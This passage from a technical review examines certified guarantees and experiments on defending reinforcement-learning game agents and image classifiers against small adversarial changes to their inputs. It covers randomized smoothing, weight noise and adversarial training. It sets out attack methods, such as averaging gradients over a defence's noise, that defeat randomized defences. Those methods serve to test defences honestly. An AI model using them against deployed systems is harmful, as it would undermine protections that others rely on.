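To apply the theorem, a defender must estimate $p$ by playing many games with noise but no attack. If a game has a range of scores, the defender bounds the probability of scoring at least $x$ for every $x$, then adds up these bounds to get a lower bound on the average score. Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 games per task and reported bounds with 95 per cent confidence.

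They tested agents on two classic control problems and two Atari games. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Mountain Car it has 999 steps to drive a car to its destination. Freeway ended after 250 steps. They shortened Pong to a single point, which takes around 100 steps, and scored it as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They also made the Atari games slightly random, because an agent in a fully predictable game could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations, which would make it perfectly robust to tampering but useless for testing. All the smoothed agents trained and played with noise.

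On Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed score against any attack was higher than an undefended agent's actual score under one practical attack, which saved its budget for steps where a wrong action would greatly lower the score. A version of that attack adapted to the smoothed agents did much less damage than the bound allows. It was unclear whether the bound was too pessimistic or the attack too weak, and later researchers did find stronger attacks.

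In a full game of Pong, the guaranteed score was no longer higher than the undefended agent's score under attack. The guarantee is based on a worst case in which one early change can ruin everything that follows, but in Pong each point starts almost afresh, with only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carrying over.

A 36-point match shows how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the agent wins 90 per cent of points unattacked, and the adversary uses a perturbation of size $\sigma$ on every point. Perturbation sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total budget is $B = \sqrt{36}\,\sigma = 6\sigma$. Even if the agent won all 10,000 of its unattacked test matches, which would establish a success rate of about 0.9997, the theorem would guarantee it less than 1 per cent of matches under attack. If the points were completely separate, though, the one-point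 bound would guarantee it 61 per cent of points, enough to win about nine matches in ten. A proof that used the structure of the game could give a much stronger guarantee, but it would no longer apply to every game.

### Guarantees for single decisions

Another approach is to certify each decision separately, with actions in place of labels. Every observation then has a certified radius within which the attacker cannot change the action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, compute this radius for agents that estimate the value of each action. Let $\tilde{Q}(a)$ be the estimated value of action $a$, averaged over noisy copies of the observation. The smoothed agent takes the action $a_1$ with the highest average, and if $a_2$ is the runner-up, the radius is

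$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}(a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}(a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right].$$

$V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the network can produce. Rescaling the averages with these bounds gives numbers between 0 and 1, which can be used like probabilities in the formula.

Wu and colleagues applied this method to agents trained in nine ways. On Freeway, the agent with the largest radii had been trained with an explicit penalty for worst-case perturbations. Agents with ordinary training or training on Gaussian noise had smaller radii, which hardly grew as $\sigma$ increased. So training with noise was not enough to give an agent decisions that smoothing could certify well. In Pong, the radius rose and fell in a regular cycle as the ball travelled back and forth. Most Pong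 agents needed a small $\sigma$, between 0.01 and 0.03, while Freeway agents could tolerate values up to 1.0.

The range of possible values is a weak point in this formula. CROP estimates it from a sample of games, but no sample covers every possible observation. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with average values of 3 and −3, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 noisy copies. If the network's values can run from −10 to 10, the radius is 0.007. A defender who assumed a range of −3.5 to 3.5 would report 0.086, about twelve times the correct radius.

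They solve this by counting votes. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the action the network ranks highest, and the vote shares replace the rescaled values in the formula. Shares always lie between 0 and 1, so there is no range to estimate. The number of copies still limits the radius. With 100 copies and the confidence level they use, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about $1.16\sigma$.

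For robots that choose continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint, almost any change to the observation alters the action slightly, so there is no useful radius within which the action is guaranteed to stay the same. Sun and colleagues take the median action over noisy copies of the observation and prove that, under attack, this median stays between two percentiles of the distribution of actions without an attack. For an attack of length $0.5\sigma$, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles.

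They also found that smoothing could greatly reduce an agent's score. On a scale where an ordinary agent averages 1.0 over three Atari games without an attack, the same agent averaged 0.42 when they smoothed it only at play time. A guaranteed lower bound on so low a score is of little use. They put a second network, trained to remove the noise, in front of the agent, and this raised the average to 0.99.

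A certified radius at every step doesn't immediately give a guarantee for the whole game. If the attack is smaller than every radius along the way, no action changes and the score stays the same. If it exceeds even one radius, the agent may reach positions it otherwise wouldn't have. Wu and colleagues handle this with a tree search. For a given attack size, the search follows every action the attacker could induce at each step to the end of the game and returns the lowest score. On Freeway this bound was often tight, equalling the score under an actual attack. On Pong it was useful only for small attacks. The search also requires a deterministic game, and the number of branches can grow very quickly.

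CROP also has a whole-game bound of the same form as policy smoothing's. The attacker can make a change of length up to $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, for a total budget of $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. Over 100 steps, an attacker limited to a tenth of $\sigma$ per step already has $B = \sigma$.

### Training for a larger radius

Since the guarantee depends on how the agent plays under noise, better training should improve it. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) set out to train agents for a larger certified radius. The whole-game radius is found by numerical search, so it is hard to calculate how to adjust the network's weights to increase it. CAMP therefore trains the network to widen the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions under noise, because a wider gap means a larger radius for that decision. The training loss penalises the network whenever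 the gap is below a target.

Adding this penalty to ordinary training made the network overestimate the value of its actions. CAMP avoids this by training a separate reference network in the normal way. The main network learns to choose the same actions as the reference network while widening the gaps.

The evaluation again used 10,000 games per certificate and the policy-smoothing theorem. The largest improvement came in a version of Cartpole where the agent sees five frames at once. At $\sigma = 0.4$, CAMP's guaranteed score there was double that of an agent trained on Gaussian noise for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also did clearly better on a driving task, but its gains on Atari were smaller. Training usually took about twice as long. For Pong, again in the one-round version, it took 27.9 GPU hours instead of 12.7.

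The comparison also included NoisyNet, which adds noise to its weights. On Cartpole its guarantees were worse than those of agents trained with noise on their observations, and at one noise level it failed completely. NoisyNet's guarantees still came from noise on the observations, so the comparison doesn't test weight noise as a defence on its own.

CAMP had little effect on the closest decisions. Over 10,000 games of Cartpole, the smallest gap between the top two action values was 0 for the other agents and at most about 0.0002 for CAMP. An attacker can change a decision that close with a very small perturbation. This is a good reason to prefer a bound on the total score, which allows some actions to change, over one that requires every action to stay the same.

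### How small the covered attacks are

For Pong, CAMP's advantage was most noticeable at total budgets between 11.25 and 63.75, measured in brightness levels out of 255. An attacker would use up a budget of 63.75 for the whole game by changing one pixel in a single frame by 63.75 levels, or every pixel in a single 84-by-84 frame by about three-quarters of a level.

Attackers in experiments usually have much larger budgets. The attack on DreamerV3 described earlier could change each of 12,288 numbers by up to 24 levels, which is a budget of about 2,660 per frame in the same units. The comparison is rough because the images and games differ, but no plausible amount of noise would close a gap that large. An agent may well survive such attacks in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

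### Several agents and an opponent's moves

Mu and colleagues extend these guarantees to teams of cooperating agents, in a model where the attacker alters what the agents see. They give each agent its own certified radius and use the smallest one as the radius for the team. Certifying four agents over 100 steps requires 400 statistical tests, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of error, as many as 20 could be wrong on average. Mu and colleagues correct for this and give more weight to agents whose actions matter more to the team's reward.

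Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the guarantee to a defender who dislikes risk. They replace the average score with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right],$$

where $X$ is the total reward and $\beta$ is negative. With $\beta = -0.1$, an agent that always scores 10 gets a value of 10, while one that scores 0 or 20 with equal probability gets about 5.7. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed scores, especially for larger attacks, but too much caution lowered them again. Here too the attacker changes only the observations.

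The proof of policy smoothing breaks down when the adversary is an opponent in a two-player game, because an opponent changes the real state. The proof compares how likely each course of the game is with and without the adversary. The game's rules contribute the same factors to both probabilities, so these factors cancel and only the Gaussian noise remains. A different opponent changes these factors, so they no longer cancel, and the theorem does not limit the difference. The success rate $p$ that a defender measures against the built-in paddle in Pong therefore gives no guarantee against a paddle trained to exploit the agent.

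Adding more noise would not solve this. Suppose a Go network receives a 1 for each point with a black stone and a 0 for every other point. One extra stone changes the input by a distance of 1, so even keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 for a single position requires $\sigma = 1$. At that noise level, someone who treated every number above one half as a stone would misread 31 per cent of the points, about 111 of the 361 on the board. The extra stone also stays on the board, so after 100 positions it contributes a total of 10 to the distance.

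A Go player should react to a new stone. If the stone threatens to capture a group, the best move changes, and a policy certified to keep its old move would lose the group. Smoothing assumes that nearby observations require the same action, which is reasonable when an attacker alters only what the AI observes, but often wrong when a legal move changes the game itself.

*Action robustness* comes somewhat closer to the two-player problem. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) considers an adversary that perturbs the agent's chosen action before it takes effect, and trains the agent to earn as much reward as possible against the most harmful such adversary. This adversary does change what happens next, but it does so by distorting the agent's own action, such as the force a robot applies, whereas a Go opponent can put a stone on any legal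 point.

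## Experiments with noise in the inputs and weights of game agents

The guarantees above cover only small attacks, so for larger ones a defender has to rely on experiments. The clean reward and the reward under attack both matter in these experiments. Noise can raise one and lower the other, and in some of the tests below it lowered both.

### Learned noise in the weights

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, introduced NoisyNet, the design mentioned earlier that puts noise into a network's parameters. In an ordinary network each weight is a single number. In NoisyNet a noisy weight is

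$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are learned and $\varepsilon$ is a random number with mean zero. For example, a weight with $\mu = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ becomes 0.45 if the draw is 1.5 and 0.25 if the draw is −0.5. Training adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the network can turn the noise down in weights where it does harm. In the DQN version, only the last layers are noisy, the ones that convert features of the image into action values. They get new noise before every action during training.

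The weight noise was meant to help the agent explore. An ordinary DQN explores by making occasional random moves, whereas a single draw of weight noise changes how the agent responds to every observation. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, NoisyNet raised DQN's median score over 57 Atari games from 83 to 123. So weight noise can increase clean reward, although Fortunato and colleagues note that some of the gain may come from easier optimisation rather than exploration.

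Nothing in this training encourages the network to keep enough noise for a defence. Some noise-free network always minimises the training loss, which is a reason to expect every $\sigma$ to shrink towards zero, but how much noise remains after training depends on the game and sometimes on the training run. Fortunato and colleagues tracked the noise in five games. In the last layer it decreased in all five, but in the layer before, it decreased only in Pong and BeamRider and grew in the other three.

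Behzadan and Munir tested NoisyNet as a defence in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*. They trained two ordinary DQNs and two NoisyNets for each of three Atari games (Enduro, Assault and Breakout). They attacked these agents with the *fast gradient sign method*, which calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would do more harm, then changes every pixel in its more harmful direction by the same amount, in this case one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who knows the agent's weights can calculate this directly. Otherwise, the attacker can train a copy by watching the agent play, and hope that changes that fool the copy will also fool the original.

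In all three games the NoisyNets lost less reward than the ordinary DQNs under both attacks, and they did particularly well when the attack came from a copy. A third attack tampered with observations during training to steer the agent towards a policy the attacker had chosen. Under this attack the ordinary DQNs got steadily worse in every game, while the NoisyNets declined much less, and hardly at all in Assault.

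These results are encouraging, but they come from only two networks of each type. Robustness can vary a lot between training runs of the same algorithm, which is why Sun and colleagues trained each of their robot-control agents 15 times and reported the median. The attack was also small compared with those of Sun and colleagues, who tested changes of up to nearly 13 brightness levels on other Atari games.

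A bigger problem is that the fast gradient sign method takes a single step. Against a noisy network, it follows the gradient for one draw of the weights, which may be the wrong direction for the next draw. An attacker can avoid this by averaging the gradient over many draws, but Behzadan and Munir didn't test this. They suggest that the randomness makes attacks transfer less well from a copy of the agent. But a NoisyNet also explores differently, so it learns different weights, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

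### Weight noise combined with adversarial training

Research on image classifiers shows how much an averaged gradient can matter. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) also let the network learn how much noise to use, but with a single scale for each layer, relative to the spread of that layer's weights. They tested it on small colour pictures against *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that repeats the gradient-sign step several times while keeping the total change within a limit. They used seven steps and a limit of 8 brightness levels.

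With ordinary training, the noise scales fell from 0.25 to below 0.01 in every layer, and the attack cut accuracy from 92 per cent to zero. The noise remained only when it was combined with adversarial training and was also on while the training attacks were computed. The first few layers then kept substantial noise, in one case 77 per cent of the spread of the weights. The network trained this way was 84.9 per cent accurate on clean pictures and 45.9 per cent under attack, compared with 83.8 and 39.1 per cent for adversarial training alone.

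When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off for testing, clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy under attack fell to 31.5 per cent, well below that of the network that had never had any noise. Training with noise had therefore not made the weights more robust, and the whole benefit came from randomness at test time. Either that randomness really protected the network or it only misdirected the attack.

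Rakin and colleagues argued that the protection was real. Their network passed a five-item checklist for misleading gradients, which includes checking whether a one-step attack does better than a many-step one. The network also kept its advantage when they increased the attack to 100 steps. But they also tried an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and on one of the two networks they tested, the average size of that change was the same with and without noise.

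Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, repeated the test on larger photographs with an attack that averages the gradient over the noise. Under a ten-step attack with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, an adversarially trained network without noise was 50.9 per cent accurate. Learned weight noise raised accuracy to 60.6 per cent. When the attack averaged 25 draws at every step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, below that of the network without noise.

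In all 16 tested combinations of network, noise placement and attack size, noise helped against the plain ten-step attack and hurt against the averaged one. It also increased clean accuracy every time, so it seems to have made the networks slightly more accurate and slightly less robust. One possible reason is that the attacks used in training also followed the gradient for a single draw of the noise, which would have made them weaker than the attacks that the noise-free network trained on.

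Behzadan and Munir's results for attackers who know the weights could have the same explanation. A NoisyNet that loses less reward under an attack computed from one draw of the noise may be harder to fool, or the attack may be less effective at exposing its weaknesses.

### Random and worst-case changes to the weights

Weight changes can also be a training tool that leaves no noise in the finished network. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds worst-case weight changes to adversarial training. At each step the algorithm first finds harmful changes to a batch of images. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss over the whole batch, works out how to improve the shifted network, and applies that improvement to the original weights. In symbols, it looks for weights $w$ that solve

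$$\min_w \max_v \rho(w+v),$$

where $v$ is the small shift and $\rho$ is the average loss on attacked images.

The aim is to reduce overfitting, which is severe in adversarial training. One network reached 84 per cent accuracy on attacked training images but only 43 per cent on attacked test images. This gap tends to be smaller if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The method raised a network's best accuracy under attack from 52.8 to 55.4 per cent and added about 8 per cent to the training time. For a larger network, accuracy under a strong set of four attacks rose from 52.6 to 54.0 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 86.1 to 85.6 per cent. One of the four attacks doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the gain.

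Random changes to the weights had much less effect than worst-case changes. A worst-case shift of half a per cent of the size of the weights greatly increased the loss, while a random shift had an obvious effect only when it was as large as the weights, 200 times bigger. The reason is the same as for random changes to images. Training with random shifts of up to 30 per cent barely improved robustness, and shifts of 60 per cent or more reduced it because the network could no longer learn its task properly.

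*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that larger worst-case shifts in the weights reduce robustness to attacks on the input. It attributes this to the capacity the network uses to resist changes in its weights, and it attributes the benefit of small shifts mainly to reduced overfitting. That benefit could be smaller for game agents, which generate new observations as they train and may overfit less than a classifier trained on the same pictures hundreds of times.

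### Adding input noise to a finished agent

The simplest way to use input noise is to add it when running a network that has already been trained. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that doing this with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced an image classifier's accuracy to chance. After training with noise, the classifier tolerated a standard deviation of 0.07 and became more robust, though less accurate on clean images.

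The DQN that Sun and colleagues smoothed only during play, after training had finished, also did badly, as described earlier. They measured its reward under attack too, and compared smoothing with RADIAL, a training method that doesn't use noise. RADIAL calculates bounds on how much any permitted change to the observation could change the network's outputs, and penalises the network when those bounds allow harmful changes. The table shows the average reward over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner under PGD attacks. Attack sizes are fractions of the brightness range, so 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels and 0.05 is nearly 13.

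| Agent | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, smoothed in play | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, smoothed with denoiser | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| RADIAL, smoothed in play | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RADIAL, smoothed with denoiser | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary agent's clean reward and gave it no protection, since even the smallest attack still reduced its score to zero. Smoothing during play hurt RADIAL about as much as a medium-sized attack. The smoothed agent scored 0.31 without an attack, while the unsmoothed one scored 0.34 under attacks of size 0.03. Smoothing helped RADIAL slightly against attacks of size 0.05, but both versions did badly at that size.

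### Training the agent to cope with the noise

The rows with a *denoiser*, the noise-removing network that Sun and colleagues put in front of the DQN, do much better. Training changes only the denoiser and leaves the DQN as it was. Let $s$ be the clean observation, $\tilde{s}$ the noisy one and $D(\tilde{s})$ the denoiser's output. Sun and colleagues train the denoiser with two losses. One is the average squared difference between the pixels of $D(\tilde{s})$ and $s$. The other depends on

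$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(D(\tilde{s}), a),$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the next observation, $Q$ is the DQN's estimate of an action's value and $\gamma$, slightly less than 1, discounts later rewards. This is the usual error for training a DQN, except that the current observation has been through the noise and the denoiser. The two losses can disagree about what matters. Erasing the ball in Pong changes very few pixels, for example, but it can greatly change the value of moving the paddle up.

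During play, the denoiser cleans every noisy copy, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. Sun and colleagues call the complete agent S-DQN. Under the largest attack, it earned 38 per cent of the reward that the ordinary agent earned without an attack. They tested all the agents with noise against a stronger attack designed for smoothed agents, so the comparison doesn't favour smoothing.

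The paper describes S-DQN built on an ordinary DQN as more robust than RADIAL, but this holds only for larger attacks. RADIAL scored 0.95 to S-DQN's 0.82 at attack size 0.01, and 0.77 to 0.66 at size 0.02. S-DQN was ahead from 0.03 upwards. Combining RADIAL with the denoiser worked about as well as RADIAL alone against the smallest attack and far better than either method against the largest, so the two defences seem to complement each other.

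For simulated walking and hopping robots, Sun and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm that trains the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. The PPO agents needed no denoiser because they tolerate Gaussian noise better than DQNs. During training, the agent acts on the median over noisy copies of its input, and PPO updates the network using games played this way. The resulting agent, S-PPO, learns to control the robot despite the noise.

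The next table gives the clean reward, followed by the lowest reward under any of four attacks, averaged over the two robots. It covers ordinary PPO and three kinds of robust training. SA-PPO penalises the policy if a small change to the observation can alter its actions. WocaR trains the agent to improve its worst-case reward. ATLA is adversarial training in the strict sense, because the agent learns alongside an adversary that tampers with its observations.

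| Training | No noise | Noise in play only | Noise in training and play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.93 / 0.23 |
| SA-PPO | 0.80 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.60 |
| WocaR | 0.90 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| ATLA | 0.83 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.99 / 0.45 |

Adding noise only during play again helped little. Training with noise increased the worst-case reward for all four methods, and the clean reward for all but WocaR. However, ordinary PPO trained with noise reached a worst-case reward of only 0.23, less than SA-PPO or WocaR reached without noise. The best worst-case reward, 0.60, came from adding noise to SA-PPO. Sun and colleagues attacked the noisy and noise-free PPO agents in the same way because they had found that adapting the attack to the noise made little difference here.

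### Smoothing after training and during training

A more recent experiment separates adversarial training from smoothing more clearly. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without colliding. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 window that marks obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. The attacker can alter these observations but not the grid. All four agents share one network, so they share its weaknesses. An agent that takes a wrong turn can also block the others.

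Ahmed's adversarial training replaces 30 per cent of the observations in each training batch with attacked versions, computed on a frozen copy of the original policy. When the attacks were computed on the policy being trained, that policy soon stopped exploring. The training also penalises the policy for changing its actions when observations change slightly. The smoothing adds a further penalty when an observation's certified radius is below a target.

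There are two ways to add this penalty to training. In the post-hoc version, a new network learns to imitate the finished policy on recorded games while increasing the radius. In the on-policy version, the agent continues to play, and the penalty applies to the positions it reaches. The table shows the percentage of agents that reached their goals and the average certified radius.

| Policy | No attack | Average of 21 tests | Worst test | Radius |
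|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| Post-hoc smoothing | 59.2 | 65.0 | 8.3 | 0.183 |
| Adversarial training, then post-hoc smoothing | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 | 0.207 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training and on-policy smoothing | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 0.141 |

The two post-hoc policies have the largest radii but would be the worst to use. Their clean success was below 60 per cent, and they failed almost completely in the worst test. Ahmed attributes this to the recorded games, which contain only positions that the old policy visited. A small mistake takes the new network to other positions, where it has not learned what to do, and it makes further mistakes. A large certified radius means only that the action is stable, and a stable action can still be bad.

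Most of the improvement in the worst test came from adversarial training, which raised success from 2.5 to 59.2 per cent. On-policy smoothing then raised it to an average of 77.5 per cent over three runs, which ranged from 72.5 to 84.2. Some of this second gain may have come from extra training, because the agents with on-policy smoothing started from the adversarially trained policy and continued training with more attacked observations and more encouragement to explore. None of the five policies received this extra training without the smoothing penalty.

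The average over the 21 tests mixes attacks with ordinary sensor faults, because eleven of the tests use random disturbances such as Gaussian noise or missing data. The 2.5 per cent success for ordinary PPO comes from a one-step attack of size 0.20. A ten-step attack of the same size, even with the best of five random starting points, left the same policy with 72.5 per cent success. More steps should normally make an attack stronger, so the ten-step attack was probably far from the worst possible. The policy with on-policy smoothing reached 82.5 per cent under the ten-step attack, a lead of 10 points over ordinary PPO. With attacks of size 0.30, the lead was 33 points.

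The final policy plays without noise. When Ahmed smoothed any of these policies in play, clean success fell to about 65 per cent, so the certified radius in the table applies to a smoothed policy that performs too poorly to be useful. Here noise was useful in training but harmful in play. S-DQN and S-PPO keep the noise in play and still earn a high clean reward, probably because they learned to act under noise.

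### The price in clean reward

Defences other than noise can also reduce clean reward. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary they could find. They used four simulated robots and no smoothing.

| Robot | Clean reward, ordinary | Clean reward, adversarial | Worst attack, ordinary | Worst attack, adversarial |
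|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training reduced the clean reward by between a third and nearly three-quarters, which may not be worthwhile if attacks are rare. For HalfCheetah, the clean reward fell by 3,636 and the reward under the worst attack rose by 1,292, so adversarial training gives the higher average only if such attacks occur in more than about 74 per cent of games. For Ant, where an attack on the ordinary agent is disastrous, the figure is about 44 per cent. A defender who cares mainly about the worst case would still choose adversarial training for all four.

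In theory, robustness need not reduce the reward an agent gets without an attacker. If no permitted change to an observation alters which action is best, some policy is optimal both with and without an attacker. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that the difficulty is finding that policy. Training improves a policy in small steps and can stop at any policy that no small step improves. A very strong adversary creates many such stopping points, where the agent is robust but gets little reward. They instead adjust the adversary's strength during training, which improved reward both with and without an attack compared with always using the strongest adversary.

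This may also help to explain why S-PPO lost so little clean reward when trained with random noise. Random noise is much weaker than a worst-case attack of the same size, so it should create fewer of these obstacles. But the loss from adversarial training also varies a great deal. Ahmed's small grid showed no loss, and ATLA reduced the clean reward of Sun and colleagues' robots by only about 5 per cent.

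A high clean reward doesn't show which agents will resist attack. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on teams of agents that control robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Teams with higher clean rewards tended to do better under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Robustness could keep changing after the clean reward had levelled off, so the choice of saved policy version mattered. Ahmed had the same experience. The version with the best clean success was usually an early and rather fragile one, while choosing by success under attack gave a later version that did slightly worse on clean observations and much better in the worst case.

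One of the three algorithms in the same experiments, MADDPG, adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training. Its teams coped best with disturbed actions, but the other two algorithms did better with disturbed observations. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the noise may not be the only reason. Across all three, robustness to disturbed actions was a poor predictor of robustness to disturbed observations, and teams that could handle a small disturbance to every agent could still fail when a single agent was heavily disturbed.

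## Experiments in which the attacker takes the noise into account

Noise can make an agent look robust merely by disrupting the attacker's calculations. Popovic and colleagues argue that noisy defences often look robust mostly because of this effect, and remain vulnerable to stronger or specially tailored attacks. A fair test therefore needs an attacker that takes the noise into account. Many of these tests involve image classifiers, but Sun and colleagues also ran them on Atari agents and simulated robots.

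### Averaging out the noise

If a network is noisy, the gradient that PGD follows changes with each draw of the noise. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the network's loss by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between draws. The gradient from a single draw then has the wrong sign for that pixel 42 per cent of the time. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so averaging 100 draws reduces it from 5 to 0.5. The average has the wrong sign only about 2 per cent of the time.

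*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, helped make this kind of correction standard. *Obfuscated gradients* are gradients that a defence has made useless to an attacker, even though the network may still be easy to fool. Randomness can cause them, as can operations with no usable gradient, such as rounding, and very long calculations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

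Against random defences they use *expectation over transformation*, a method that Athalye had introduced with other colleagues in 2017. If $t$ is a random change to the image $x$, and $L$ is the loss, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x)).$$

The attacker draws $k$ random changes, computes the gradient through each and takes a step along the average gradient. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the noise, but not the draw the defender will use.

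Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six switched off random neurons in every layer. Its inventors had tested it only with a single-step attack. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step cut its accuracy to 9 per cent with changes of up to about 4 brightness levels, and to zero with changes of up to 8.

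Another of the six randomly resized each image and added a blank border before the network processed it. Its inventors had tested it against an attack that used a small set of fixed sizes and borders, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8 per cent. They had dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation reduced its accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, so the result didn't depend on lucky draws.

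Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. It remained 47 per cent accurate under the new attacks, which did not undermine its inventors' claims.

Averaging makes an attack slower, since 100 draws require 100 gradient calculations per step. Athalye and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count as robustness, because a network is no harder to fool if the attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

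### The Smoothed Attack on game agents

Sun and colleagues designed their *Smoothed Attack* for agents that act on noisy copies of an observation. Ordinary PGD leaves the noise out of its calculation, although the agent never acts on a noise-free image. The Smoothed Attack adds Gaussian noise of the size the defender chose before each gradient step, then changes the image to make the agent's preferred action less likely.

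The attack uses one new noise draw per step instead of averaging many. This can still work because errors partly cancel over many steps. In the one-pixel example above, about 58 of 100 steps would go in the harmful direction and 42 in the other, for a net movement of 16 steps.

The table shows the scores of S-DQN, the agent with a denoiser described earlier, when the attacker could change every pixel by nearly 13 brightness levels. It also includes PA-AD, an attack in which a network trained by reinforcement learning chooses how to shift the agent's decision. A gradient step then finds a change to the image that has this effect.

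| Game | No attack | PGD | Smoothed PGD | PA-AD | Smoothed PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss | | 23.6% | 61.8% | 48.1% | 55.4% |

Attacks that took the noise into account raised the average loss from 23.6 to 61.8 per cent and reduced the RoadRunner agent's score to zero. The Freeway agent would have seemed almost immune if it had been tested only with ordinary PGD.

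The gap is much smaller for PA-AD, probably because a learned attacker trains against the noisy agent and learns what works on average. An opponent in a two-player game also averages over the noise by playing many games. The noise can still slow it down. If noise makes the standard deviation of the results ten times as large, the opponent needs about 100 times as many games to estimate the value of a move equally well.

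Scores in Pong barely changed under any of the four attacks, whereas an ordinary DQN without noise lost every point under PGD. The size of the noise mattered a great deal here. These are the scores of S-DQN under the same Smoothed PGD attack. The noise's standard deviation is given as a fraction of the brightness range, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on this scale.

| Noise | Pong, no attack | Pong, attacked | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, attacked |
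|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | −20.8 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | −20.6 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 20.2 |

Noise of 0.05 or less gave no protection against this attack in either game. Noise of 0.10 protected the Pong agent and barely reduced its clean reward, while protecting the Freeway agent took noise of 0.15 and reduced its clean reward by more than a fifth. This fits the theory of smoothing, in which noise protects against changes that are small compared with it. But more noise also makes a gradient from a single draw less reliable, so the attack may have become weaker. Testing an attack that averages the gradient over many draws at every step would help to separate these explanations.

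The strongest evidence that smoothing adds real protection comes from combining it with RADIAL, the training method that penalises harmful changes in the network's outputs. Without noise, the RADIAL agent scored −21.0 in Pong, 21.0 in Freeway and 620 in RoadRunner under PGD. With noise and a denoiser, it did much better in all three games, even against attacks that allowed for the noise. It scored 20.8, 32.0 and 13,020 under Smoothed PGD, and 14.0, 32.0 and 11,220 under Smoothed PA-AD.

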